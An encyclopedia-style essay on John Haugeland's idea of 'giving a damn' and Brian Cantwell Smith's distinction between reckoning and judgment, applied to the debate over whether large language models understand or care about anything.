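# John Haugeland's "giving a damn" in debates over whether AI understands or cares

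## What Haugeland meant by giving a damn

"Giving a damn" is the American philosopher John Haugeland's phrase for having things matter to you because who you are is at stake in them. Haugeland held that only a being that gives a damn can understand anything, even a sentence of English. In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Philosophers have taken up the phrase again since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They disagree over whether these systems understand what they write, care about anything, or have goals of their own. Haugeland died in 2010, before LLMs appeared, so others have applied his idea to them. Brian Cantwell Smith reworked the idea at book length in *The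 Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Haugeland's "giving a damn" is roughly a colloquial American version of *Sorge*, or care, a term from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) describes human beings as entities for whom their own being is an issue, and *Sorge* is his word for the structure of such a life. One of Haugeland's mentors at Berkeley, where he finished his doctorate in 1976, was Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI who drew on Heidegger. Dreyfus argued that nobody could write common sense down as a catalogue of facts and rules, since most of it is implicit and all of it keeps changing.

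The AI programs of the 1970s mostly manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, Haugeland named this approach "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI. Two claims define it. The first is that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, even if subconsciously. The second is that thinking reasonably amounts to automatically manipulating internal symbols, each with a definite meaning. Neural networks such as LLMs fall outside that definition, so an objection aimed only at GOFAI would not apply to them. The objection about caring does not refer to any mechanism, so people can still argue about whether it applies to LLMs.

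### The four holisms

In the 1979 essay, holism is the thesis that one can understand a part, such as a sentence, only in light of some larger whole. Haugeland describes four such wholes. In *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), the philosopher Joseph Lemelin discusses each in relation to current AI.

Haugeland explains the first holism, that of intentional interpretation, with a chess-playing machine. Suppose somebody claims that an unfamiliar object plays chess, and a sceptic thinks it only shuffles pieces about. The claimant has to specify the object's inputs and outputs, supply a reliable manual for translating the outputs into moves, and then let the sceptic play a game against it. No single move can settle the matter, because whether a move is legal or sensible depends on the position that earlier moves produced. The rules also determine what the pieces are, so bottle caps can serve as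 rooks as long as the same caps keep the same roles. Haugeland calls this a "prior" holism because the rules are in place before play starts. It also underlies W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment about translating a wholly unknown language and, Lemelin adds, Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the policy of explaining a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. This is a low standard, and Haugeland introduces it mainly for contrast.

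Common-sense holism requires more. In Haugeland's example "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", grammar allows "it" to be the bathtub. A reader picks the raincoat without noticing the choice, because people put wet coats somewhere to dry. In "Though his blouse draped stylishly, the toreador's pants seemed painted on", the reader has to see that the pants are not literally painted and that baggy trousers are dangerous near a bull. A grammar and a dictionary supply none of this. The reader must also ignore some details, such as the raincoat's colour and its position in the tub, and no list drawn up beforehand specifies which ones. Haugeland calls this "real-time holism" because any piece of common sense may turn out to bear on the next sentence. GOFAI programs handled this badly, but Lemelin reports that ChatGPT gets the raincoat example right and can explain why.

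In situation holism, the ambiguity lies in the circumstances a passage describes, and the reader has to think back and ahead to resolve it. Haugeland's example is the mystery novel, whose author scatters and disguises the important cues. The meaning of a remark about a locked window depends on whether the butler is lying, and the reader can't tell that this is the remark to read carefully without some sense of the whole plot.

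Existential holism holds that a reader needs concern with his or her own life, as well as knowledge and skill in using it. Only a being that cares about who it is, Haugeland writes, can care about guilt or folly, about achievement, about life or death, "and only such a being can read." If a story is about a man who betrays a friend to keep his job, a reader that doesn't care what sort of person it is might accurately report who did what, and even predict the friend's anger. On Haugeland's view, that reader would still have missed what the story means, because shame and loyalty would be only labels to it.

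Haugeland applies this to machines in only a couple of sentences, and he hedges nearly every clause. Concern with who one is, he says, is "at least one issue" that plausibly matters to people for its own sake. Machines "(at present)" have no personality, he argues, so they cannot be personally involved in anything, and "(on these grounds)" nothing can really matter to them. The argument seems to need the unstated premise that things matter to a being only if something matters to it for its own sake. Even with that premise, "at least one" leaves a gap, since a machine might lack a personality and yet have something else that mattered to it for its own sake. Haugeland intends the requirement that a being must care in order to understand to apply to any being, but the words "at present" limit his claim that computers fail to meet it to the computers of 1979.

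Haugeland thinks that understanding nearly all language requires giving a damn. He exempts a few narrow domains, such as chess, the analysis of mass spectra and airline bookings, but says that elsewhere "the most ordinary conversations are fraught with life and all its meanings". He sees no reason to think that following everyday talk differs in kind from appreciating literature. But this only shifts the burden of proof to those who think it does. The case for caring is much more persuasive for the story of the betrayed friend than for the raincoat, and one can consistently accept it for the story without accepting it for the raincoat.

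### Commitment and responsibility

Haugeland changed his account of what it means to care about who one is. In "Heidegger on Being a Person" (1982), he described people as members of communities of conformists, who imitate their neighbours and also keep them in line. Self-criticism there meant settling conflicts among the roles one already has. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Dasein Disclosed*, the posthumous collection of his papers on Heidegger, he later reversed course and declared that owning one's life "cannot be understood in social-normative terms at all". In his later account, commitment took the place of fitting in.

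In essays such as "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland uses "commitment" to mean holding oneself to the standards that make a kind of object what it is, and being ready to revise those standards or give them up if they fail. Chess is again the simplest example. Rooks exist only because players insist on how they move, so someone who is really playing chess will object if a rook turns up on a square it could not legally have reached. The sciences work in a similar way, except that scientists cannot make the things they study conform to their standards. A biologist who studies cell division relies on standards for what counts as a cell and what cells can and cannot do. When an observation violates those standards, the biologist has to either find a mistake in the observation or change or abandon the standards.

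What scientists must revise depends on how deep the problem goes. "Authentic Intentionality" (2002) distinguishes three levels at which they must criticise their own work. They first ask whether they carried out the experiment correctly. If they did, they ask whether that type of experiment really tests the hypothesis by the field's accepted norms. They ask whether the whole framework is wrong only if the problem remains after both questions. Haugeland took this last possibility from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who distinguished normal research within a framework from the revolutions that replace one.

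Scientists who give up a framework lose something personal, so commitment to a framework is tied to caring about who one is. "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" Haugeland asks. A scientist who could switch frameworks without personal loss had nothing at stake in the old one. But refusing ever to let go would be loyalty to a habit, and the objects could no longer prove the framework wrong. "Truth and Finitude" (2000) describes a position between these two, in which taking responsibility for a framework means treating it as mattering without taking it for granted, and so staying free to take it back. Haugeland calls that freedom a burden and says nobody should use it easily or casually.

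Lemelin treats this capacity for responsibility as another description of giving a damn. This is an interpretation, since Haugeland's 1979 argument about machines is based on personality and personal involvement. But it is a natural interpretation, and it supplies most of the earlier phrase's meaning.

Haugeland's *Authentic intentionality* (2002) makes a second, more ambitious argument about machines. It starts from the premise that cognition presupposes intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief or a sentence is. If cognition is computation, then computation must presuppose intentionality too. Some intentionality is derivative. A road sign, for example, is about the bend ahead only because people gave it that meaning. Original intentionality isn't derived from anything else in this way. Haugeland also separates genuine intentionality from an "ersatz" kind that only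 looks like it, and he puts robots and non-human animals in the ersatz class. Genuine intentionality can be "ordinary" or "authentic", depending on the kind of responsibility involved.

In *Computationalism* (2011), a review of the volume that first carried the essay, the computer scientist Susan Stepney summarizes the argument. Genuine intentionality requires objective knowledge, meaning beliefs that are true of their objects and not by accident. Science reaches such truths through experiment and criticism, and scientists are responsible for that criticism. So genuine intentionality requires responsibility, and since no animal or robot can accept responsibility, none has genuine intentionality, or cognition. If this is right, even a complete description of what a brain computes would not be enough for cognitive science to explain authentic intentionality.

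Stepney accepts Haugeland's account of science but rejects most of the rest. She mainly objects that science is a special way of acquiring knowledge, and that we built its apparatus because ordinary knowledge does not come that way. She offers the immune system as an extreme case. Its antibodies match features of the environment, and selection makes the match non-accidental without any scientist involved. Haugeland had said that he could make basically the same case for common-sense knowledge, "perhaps with more work and less clarity", but he did not make it there. He could answer that an antibody is not a belief and that nothing in the immune system takes it to be true or false. That answer is fair, but he would still need an account of belief that doesn't already assume responsibility.

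Her other objection, which she calls the minor one, is a bigger problem for the conclusion about robots. She asks why somebody couldn't program a machine to carry out the criticism. Haugeland needs to distinguish performing all three levels of criticism from being responsible for them, and his basis for the distinction is the scientist's fear for a professional identity. The argument therefore returns to the question from 1979 of whether anything is at stake for the machine.

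The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer has a related worry about Haugeland's use of Heidegger. In the years just before *Being and Time*, Heidegger rejected the idea that a scientific model of truth suits the basic priorities of a life. The reviewer finds Haugeland closer here to the late work of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, and judges the analysis more Haugeland's than Heidegger's. The analysis may still be right, but Haugeland cannot cite Heidegger's authority for the comparison with science, on which much of his later account depends.

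### Caring, feeling and staying alive

Giving a damn is a commitment, though it is easy to confuse with an emotion. Unlike an emotion, it has to last even when the scientist is bored with cells. The two are still connected. Lemelin describes care as "mooded, embedded existence" and warns against underestimating the part that moods play in it.

Neither argument has a premise about whether machines have conscious experiences. Haugeland argues that animals lack genuine intentionality because they cannot take responsibility, and his reasoning does not depend on whether they feel pain. Proof that a computer had experiences would therefore not settle whether it gave a damn.

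Haugeland also doesn't mean the drive to stay alive. A bacterium swims away from poison, but it has no self-understanding that the poison could threaten. Following Heidegger, Haugeland wrote a good deal about death, but Lemelin distinguishes this kind of death from biological perishing. It is the death of a way of living, along with the standards that made sense of it and the self-understanding that depended on them. For example, a chemist of the old school could live for decades after the old chemistry had died.

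### Helm and the missing account of caring

These contrasts narrow the idea down but don't fully explain what caring is. Lemelin, a sympathetic reader, finds the 1979 explanation "thin". He says it leaves the impression that giving a damn is an ability to read oneself into a situation, which is hardly more than the skill a reader needs for mystery novels. If that were all, existential holism would be no different from situation holism, and a system that could follow the plot would have everything it needed. Lemelin's remedy is to read the early essay through Haugeland's later work on Heidegger.

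The philosopher Bennett Helm took a different approach in *Giving a Damn* (2017), a volume of essays on Haugeland's work edited by Zed Adams and Jacob Browning. In his chapter, "Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring", he uses the emotions to fill gaps in Haugeland's existentialist ontology. Helm had already developed a theory of caring in *Emotional Reason* (2001), where caring about something means having a rationally connected pattern of emotions centred on it. Someone who cares about a garden fears the frost, feels relief when it passes and gets angry if the neighbour's dog damages the plants. If they feared the frost every year but never felt relief when it passed, we would start to doubt that they cared. Because no single feeling amounts to caring on this theory, caring remains distinct from passing emotion. But a being with no emotions could not care about anything, which is a more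 definite condition than any Haugeland set in 1979.

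## Brian Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith applied Haugeland's idea of caring to the neural networks that had replaced GOFAI. Smith (1950–2025) was a Canadian philosopher who trained in computer science at MIT. For his doctorate, he developed 3-LISP, a programming language in which a computer could reflect on its own operations, according to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*. He dedicated *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to Haugeland, a close friend. In it he argues that AI systems have become astonishingly good at what he calls reckoning, but that no approach then in use or under discussion would give them judgment.

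### Islands and objects

Smith blames GOFAI's failure on its designers' assumption that the world comes already divided into separate objects with definite properties, so that each symbol in a program could stand for one of them. His counterexample, which Paul Taylor explains in the London Review of Books essay *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate*, is the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. On a map, every island has a clear outline. An aerial photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it hard to tell where an island ends or even how many there are. Smith thinks this difficulty arises because the world contains more detail than any set of concepts can capture, whereas philosophers would usually say that the word "island" is vague.

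Smith uses "registration" to mean finding the world intelligible as containing objects, properties and relations. How people register a stretch of water depends on what they are doing there, so a kayaker and a land surveyor might count the islands differently. GOFAI programs did not register the world themselves, because their programmers had already done it for them. Taylor, who works on medical computing, gives an example of how this can go wrong. One standard medical vocabulary classes arteries as soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue means anything that isn't bone. It follows logically that a swollen aorta is a soft-tissue disorder, but doctors don't think of it that way.

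Neural networks start below the level of ready-made objects. In his Scientific American essay *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith says GOFAI programs drew long chains of inferences from a few closely related variables, while neural networks draw short ones from enormous numbers of loosely related variables. A network that finds lung cancer in an X-ray can also retain the tumour's density and shape, which may matter for choosing a drug. Smith considers this a real advance and grants that some game-playing systems learn to register their small worlds on their own. But he classes both kinds of AI as reckoning, because both manipulate representations they receive as input.

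### The two definitions

Smith took the word "reckoning" from Thomas Hobbes, who held that reason is nothing but reckoning. Smith defines it as manipulating representations, or behaving in other ways that we can interpret as meaningful, without being able to understand what the representations are about. For example, when someone counts apples with a pocket calculator, the 7 on its display means seven apples to that person but nothing to the calculator. In the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith counts reckoning and judgment as two kinds of intelligence, and he doesn't use "reckoning" as an insult.

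Smith defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and adds that it has to suit the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for over thirty years, recalls in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) that he spoke of a "dispassionate passion". He also had in mind the everyday sense of the word, as when we say that somebody lacks judgment, and he compares judgment to *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom.

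These definitions classify systems rather than tasks, based on what the systems understand and care about. They set no limit on how well a reckoning system can perform.

### What judgment requires

Smith begins his essay by saying that a system with judgment must register the world in ways that suit the circumstances. It must be oriented toward the world itself as well as toward the representations it receives. It must be able to tell appearance from reality, and defer to reality when the two conflict. It must also be vulnerable to real threats and care about what it is thinking about, or "give a damn", a phrase Smith borrows from Haugeland. Finally, it must be committed to the world as a single whole, and hold both the objects it registers and its way of registering them accountable to that world.

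An example from the book, which Lucy Keer quotes at length in her review *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), shows how demanding it is to be oriented toward the world. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that happens to fit it. He doesn't object to the mistake itself, since a person might not have noticed the swap either. But the user meant the original stick, and on discovering the swap would say that the file had gone to the wrong place.

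Checking the stick's serial number would defeat this trickster, but a serial number is just another description, and a better trickster could duplicate it. Smith says that at the moment of copying there need be no physical difference for the computer to detect. For the same reason, he thinks it isn't enough to give a machine a body and connect it directly to its surroundings, as researchers on "embodied" cognition had hoped. In his view, representation exists to keep a system answerable to things beyond its immediate causal reach, and it does so with the help of a vast network of social practices. His appeal to social practices makes the example less decisive than it looks, because a software agent that kept track of whose stick was whose, queried discrepancies and went back to recover a misdirected file would be taking part in some of those practices.

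Smith illustrates the last requirement with a cup of coffee. If he seemed to see the cup on his desk leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had begun, and he would look for the mistake. His whole way of registering the scene might be wrong, and he would then have to replace it. Haugeland's biologist faces the same choice after observing something that no cell should do. Smith adds that no stock of facts, however large, could prepare a system for every such case. He compares a system that relies on stored facts to a child who protests, "But I did everything you said!" after letting a catastrophe happen.

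In the book he also requires a sense of self. He argues that a system can't take an object to be an object until it takes itself to be a knower that can do so. In the coffee cup example, Smith can think "I must have blinked" only if he has some idea of himself as a perceiver who can get things wrong. Even if a system can tell the difference between getting things right and getting them wrong, that difference also has to matter to it.

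### What Smith changed

Smith keeps Haugeland's central claim that a system can't understand anything unless something is at stake for it. He adds the account of registration, the application to machine learning, and ethics. Haugeland's scientists hold themselves to the standards of their field, but his account doesn't require them to be just or humane. A swindler might pay close attention to reality, revise a failing scheme at once and stake his identity on being the best at swindling. He could well give a damn in Haugeland's sense, but he would not have judgment in Smith's sense.

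Maya Krishnan, who reviewed the book, observed that this ethical content has no obvious source in Heidegger, on whom Smith otherwise relies. The ethical content might still be right, but it needs a separate argument. It also makes Smith's verdict on machines harder to interpret, because a machine could lack judgment by having no stake in the world or by lacking decency, which are very different defects.

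Smith also attributes care to more creatures than Haugeland does. Joshua Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, reports that for Smith every living creature has some commitment to the world, since a bad decision may kill it. Haugeland had put animals in the same class as robots. Schrier concludes that AI may lack a body to suffer the consequences more than it lacks a brain. On that reading, a robot whose errors could destroy it might have part of what judgment needs. Haugeland would say the robot had none of it unless it also had a self-understanding to lose.

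Keer admires the book but can't tell how much of it describes a mechanism and how much is a sketch for some future theory to complete. Her uncertainty seems justified. The USB example isolates a definite ability, which is keeping track of a particular thing when a description fits something else. "Taking an object as an object" is much less definite, and Smith gives no way to test whether a system does it. David Chapman, who had not read the book, suggested in a comment on Keer's review that nobody clearly understands what actually caring about the world would be. If so, Smith has named something important without being able to specify it, and this makes it a weak basis for predicting what engineers will fail to build.

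Smith did not rule out machine judgment. Schrier notes that Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and repeatedly said that his arguments don't exclude genuinely intelligent AI. He even expected that people would have to learn to live with synthetic intelligent creatures. But he denied that more data, faster processors and better algorithms would enable existing methods to achieve judgment, and he wrote that no approach had "even begun to wrestle with" what constructing it would involve. The subtitle of Tim Crane's review in The Times Literary Supplement, *Computers don't give a damn* (2020), refers to the "improbability" of genuine thinking machines, which is the most that Smith's arguments support.

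### Which tasks need judgment?

Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would start to expect human thinking to resemble it. He therefore wanted people to use AI only where they were prepared to take responsibility for the data, inferences and registration schemes it relied on.

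Mitchell shares both fears. In a comment on her tribute, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI and litigation says that the first is already coming true, because firms use AI for work that needs judgment and lawyers file documents citing cases that the software invented. But those lawyers were human beings with the capacity for judgment, and this didn't help their clients because the lawyers didn't check the citations, though they could have.

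*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay in Ethics and International Affairs, develops this objection. The reviewer finds Smith's conception of judgment highly idealized, and Smith himself concedes that people often fall short of it. Anyone arguing for keeping a human in charge of a decision would therefore have to show how often humans exercise judgment and whether their failures do more harm than the machine's. The machine might sometimes do less harm, even when the decision seems to call for judgment.

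The reviewer also complains that Smith never explains how to tell which tasks need judgment. The boundary has moved before. In the eighteenth century people took prodigious mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but it came to seem mindless once machines could calculate. Moral theories also disagree about the boundary. A utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, could regard even a moral decision as an enormous calculation. The reviewer suggests, drawing on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that political decisions need judgment and purely technical ones don't. This distinction is of limited use because people often disagree about whether a decision is purely technical. For example, some people see the risk-score threshold for keeping a prisoner in jail as a statistical setting, while others see it as a question of justice.

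According to Taylor, Smith did commit himself on one task, arguing that driving a car safely through a city would require judgment. Taylor thought it at least possible that careful engineering could make a car safe enough without the car knowing what it was doing, much as a computer can beat any human at chess without knowing what chess is. Companies now run driverless taxis in several American cities, which favours Taylor's view. Smith's defenders could say that the cars will eventually meet a situation they can't handle, and they may be right, but the same is true of human drivers.

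### Mathematics as a test

Smith published the book in 2019, before large language models became widely used, and his description of what neural networks do is now out of date. He associated theorem proving with GOFAI and described neural networks as good at shallow inference. In her 2026 tribute, Mitchell mentions the gold medals that AI systems have won in mathematics competitions. A hard competition problem requires a long chain of correct steps, and systems built on neural networks now produce such chains. They have also proved results that mathematicians had not.

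Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment is unaffected, however. Mitchell counts the medals as reckoning, along with writing complex code, predicting the structure of proteins and holding fluent conversations. This fits Smith's definition, under which a system reckons if it doesn't understand what its representations are about. A proof can be correct even if its author didn't understand it, so a machine could prove every theorem that humans care about and still only be reckoning.

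Taken strictly, the distinction between reckoning and judgment does not rule out any performance. Schrier's review tried to draw a prediction from it, claiming that no existing algorithm could, even in principle, balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. Chatbots now do things that look very much like both. If told that a coffee cup has jumped into the air, a chatbot will suggest that somebody bumped the desk. One could reply that the chatbot is imitating balking it learned from human text and has no stake in whether the cup moved. That may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than the behaviour.

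This doesn't make the distinction empty. A defendant might reasonably object to being sentenced by a machine, even one that always reached the same decision as a wise judge, on the grounds that nothing in the machine could be responsible for the sentence. No improvement in performance would answer that kind of objection. Smith's first fear is partly of this kind, but it also involves a prediction that reckoning systems will go wrong in situations that require judgment. Good performance by machines counts against that prediction, so readers need to keep the prediction separate from the point about responsibility.

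A harder test within mathematics would concern registration. Competition problems are stated in terms that people have already chosen, but mathematicians sometimes make progress by deciding that the existing terms are wrong and defining a new kind of object. This resembles what Smith thought intelligence was mainly for. If a machine did this regularly and well, and dropped its own definitions when they proved unfruitful, it would be holding a registration scheme to account in at least one domain. Smith could still ask whether the machine cared, but it would have met more of his other requirements.

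Mitchell nevertheless says Smith's statement that no approach has begun to address judgment is still true. One of her reasons is that language models depend entirely on registration that humans have already done, since the models receive the world "on a silver platter" as written text. Another is that AI still can't deal reliably with whatever falls outside its training. She illustrates this with a Sesame Street book in which Grover tours a museum of everything in the world and finds a last door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors. Her third reason, the closest to Haugeland, is that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but don't have any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

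Only the third of these doesn't depend on how capable the systems become. Unreliability in new situations is a matter of degree, and engineers can reduce it. The systems do depend on human text, but children also learn to register the world largely from people who already do, so Mitchell needs to explain why learning this way disqualifies a machine and not a child. She could say that a child goes on to test what it was taught against a world that can hurt it, but that argument again relies on stakes. She adds "At least that's my view" to her point about stakes, and presents it more as an opinion than an argument.

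Others who knew Smith disagree about whether language models undermine his critique. At a University of Toronto event in his honour in February 2026, the consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere said that language models bear out the critique and have not moved beyond it, according to the university's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern machine learning, used to argue the opposite in friendly debates with Smith. He told the university that current chatbots really do understand what they are saying, and in the same way that people do.

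## Does understanding language require caring?

Hinton's claim that chatbots understand in the same way people do contradicts an argument that philosophers have drawn from Haugeland's 1979 essay. Haugeland never set it out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding a text requires grasping what matters in it.
2. Things can matter only to a being that is concerned with who it is.
3. LLMs are not concerned with who they are.
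4. Therefore, LLMs do not understand texts.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about grasping what matters in a text, while the second is about things mattering to the reader. A historian can see that the seating order at a royal dinner mattered to a duke without caring about it herself. To make the argument valid, one has to add the premise that only a being to whom something matters can grasp what matters to anybody else. That premise is plausible, and Haugeland seems to have believed it, but people rarely state it even though most of the argument depends on it.

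The word "matters" is also ambiguous. The raincoat's colour doesn't matter to the sentence about the bathtub because it has no bearing on what "it" refers to. The job matters to the man who betrays his friend because he stands to lose it. If the first premise is about what bears on interpretation, it is true of every text, but a system might pick out the relevant details with nothing at stake for it. If the premise is about what somebody stands to lose, it doesn't obviously apply to a washing machine manual.

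### What Lemelin concedes

Lemelin, writing in *Continental Philosophy Review*, defends the argument but accepts that LLMs now meet the standards Haugeland set with his first three holisms, which cover interpretation by rules, common sense and the grasp of a whole situation. For the third, he points to the attention mechanism, which relates each word to others that may be far back in the text.

The raincoat sentence resembles the Winograd schemas, test sentences whose pronouns take common sense to resolve. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, tried a similar pair on LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. LaMDA took the bottle to be what broke when he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and picked the violin when he wrote that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the answer has to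 come from knowing which things are fragile. Lemelin notes that the researchers who used to run the Winograd challenge, including the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, have conceded that LLMs beat it.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun questioned whether Winograd schemas had ever tested common sense. They may be right. If so, Haugeland's raincoat sentence would also be a poor test, because it has the same form.

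Lemelin sees no sign of a principled limit on what LLMs can output, and he thinks recent progress should humble anyone who argues about what computers can't do. He replies that matching human performance, however closely, was never enough for understanding, and he doesn't look for a harder sentence to test LLMs with.

### Additive and transformative views

He takes the distinction behind this reply from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who was writing about people and animals. On an additive view, a person and a dog share the same power of perception, and the person also has reason. On a transformative view, having reason changes what perceiving is. Boyle grants that people and dogs have something in common, but he describes it as a generic structure that each realises differently, so they share no separable part.

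Lemelin applies the distinction between additive and transformative theories of reason to caring. An additive theorist would say that people and LLMs share an ability to interpret text, and that people also have a self that cares. On the transformative view, caring changes the ability to interpret, so people and LLMs never shared it. Lemelin finds additive thinking on both sides of the debate. Some people expect understanding to emerge from more parameters, data or modules, while others deny that LLMs understand because they lack one special ingredient but are otherwise similar to people. Lemelin admits that Haugeland's essay invites an additive reading, since it moves from one holism to the next as if each were a benchmark.

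The usual argument against Haugeland compares birds and aeroplanes. It holds that denying that an LLM understands because it works differently from a person is as foolish as denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Lemelin answers that the comparison assumes the LLM's ability is equivalent to the person's, which Haugeland denies. *Large Models of What?* (2024) uses flight to support a sceptical conclusion. It argues that aeronautical engineers and zoologists have different aims, and that the success of LLM engineers in producing language-like text likewise tells us little about human linguistic activity.

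The comparison with flight can't settle the matter for either side. It works for aeroplanes because everybody agrees that flying means staying up in the air and getting somewhere, but there is no agreed equivalent for understanding.

Lemelin's positive case draws on Heidegger, who holds that care is structured in time. People inherit a world they didn't choose, they are absorbed in present routines, and they understand themselves through what they might become. Heidegger holds that none of these comes first or exists without the others. Lemelin matches them to three of Haugeland's four holisms. Common sense is inherited from the past, fixed rules such as those of chess belong to the present, and following a plot means projecting possible futures. If he is right, existential holism unites the other three rather than being a separate fourth kind.

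Lemelin's matching of holisms to times is a little forced, since Haugeland called common sense "real-time" holism and Lemelin assigns it to the past. More importantly, the time structure doesn't by itself exclude LLMs. If they meet the standards of all three holisms, as Lemelin grants, they combine background knowledge, rules and expectations about the plot. He excludes them because they have no way of life that could collapse. So the argument from time depends on the argument from stakes, and it works only if having something at stake is necessary for understanding.

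Lemelin draws on Haugeland's account of the biologist's commitment to standards to argue that without such commitments, thought has no objects. An LLM would then have words about raincoats but be unable to think about raincoats themselves. On this view, nobody could add caring later, because the system would have nothing yet to care about. But the argument works only if Haugeland's account of how biologists think about cells also applies to raincoats.

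### A reader who doesn't care

For Haugeland, understanding a story requires readers to care about their own lives, but they needn't care about the plot. A translator might take on a romance novel for the money, find the heroine tiresome and not mind whether she marries, yet still get every slight and reconciliation right. She clearly understands the novel. This is consistent with Haugeland's view, because she has a professional reputation to protect and has presumably been slighted herself.

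A reader who no longer cares about anything is a harder case. Suppose an illness leaves a retired judge with no interest in his family, his past or what people think of him. He reads the story of the betrayed friend and explains correctly why the man will be ashamed and why his apology will sound insulting. Does the judge understand the story?

A defender of Haugeland could say that the judge still cares in the relevant sense, since caring is a way of living rather than a feeling, and apathy is one way of living. This saves the premise, but if complete indifference counts as caring, it's hard to see what could show that a person didn't care, or why a machine shouldn't count as caring too.

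It is more natural to say the judge understands shame because he used to feel it. But then understanding requires only a past in which things mattered, which raises the question of whether that past must be the reader's own. LLMs learn from the writing of millions of people to whom things mattered a great deal.

Agüera y Arcas discusses Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote that she had built her own colour scheme from language and her other senses. She distinguished the red of warm blood from "the red of hell and hate". Keller evidently understood a good deal about colour without seeing it. If language can convey that much about colour, it might also convey a good deal about shame. However, Keller could connect colour words to warmth, smell and the concerns of her own life. A system to which nothing mattered would have no such base. Her case therefore weakens the claim that readers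 need first-hand experience of each thing they read about, but it doesn't show that they could understand what they read without any experience at all.

The phrase "who it is" is also a problem. A two-year-old screaming for a lost toy has hardly any idea of who she is, but the toy clearly matters to her. Haugeland must therefore mean a richer kind of mattering, the kind involved in guilt or self-respect. The second premise is then close to true by definition, since guilt is about who one is, but the argument now covers only texts that involve guilt, self-respect and the like, and not a note saying where the car keys are.

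### Browning on answering for what one says

*Personhood and AI* (Browning 2024) makes a different argument, that LLMs don't understand us because they lack personhood and social responsibility. Browning and LeCun had already made a related point in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*. They observe that any of us could type out a troll's tirade, but most of us don't, because we don't believe it and might be run out of town for writing it. The chatbots of the time would produce one after a small change of prompt. Developers have since made this much rarer, though Browning could fairly reply that being trained to be polite is different from having a reputation to lose.

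Browning gives the fullest version of his argument in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*. He argues that people who use language make assertions and promises that others rely on, and that someone who made a promise yesterday still has to honour it today. If a chatbot promises to remind you of something in a week, it can do so only if a programmer has given it a way to make a note, and Browning credits the programmer with any success. He concludes that a speaker who can't take responsibility for its claims doesn't know what it is talking about.

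Browning co-edited *Giving a Damn*, but his argument depends less on Haugeland's work than one might expect. The recent paper he discusses in the interview borrows Haugeland's baseball metaphor, assigning theories of intentionality to positions on the field, but it takes its conditions for intentionality from Immanuel Kant. Those conditions, which don't include caring, are logical competence, rationality, a grasp of an objective world, and a unified self that persists and answers for its beliefs. Browning requires a self because he thinks a mind can't recognise a lasting world unless something in the mind lasts too. One could therefore reject everything Haugeland wrote about caring and still accept Browning's argument. The argument is closest to Haugeland's later work on commitment, in which a thinker also has to stand by what he or she has said.

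The reminder is a weak example. People use diaries and alarms to keep promises, and we still credit them rather than whoever made the diary or alarm. A better version of the point is that a person who forgets a promise is open to blame and may lose a friend. But that point is about making claims, and the original question was about reading. A habitual liar who breaks every promise still understands them all. Browning could say that we can still hold the liar to account, but this is a fact about the liar's standing among other people, and it isn't obvious why comprehension should depend on it.

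Browning also grants that LLMs understand in the loose sense of being competent with language. He denies that they have a deeper comprehension, partly because of failures such as a model's suggestion, reported in a 2022 paper, to get a couch onto a roof by inflating it. Such examples date quickly, but his argument from responsibility doesn't depend on them.

### Understanding without caring

Agüera y Arcas thinks that the statistics LLMs learn amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Teachers test whether students understand a concept, and researchers can test a model the same way. He gave LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a cushion. When asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA gave the drawer as its answer. Answering correctly requires keeping Alice's beliefs separate from the facts. He sees no way to distinguish real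 understanding from fake, so he proposes that we retire the idea of fake understanding until somebody finds a way.

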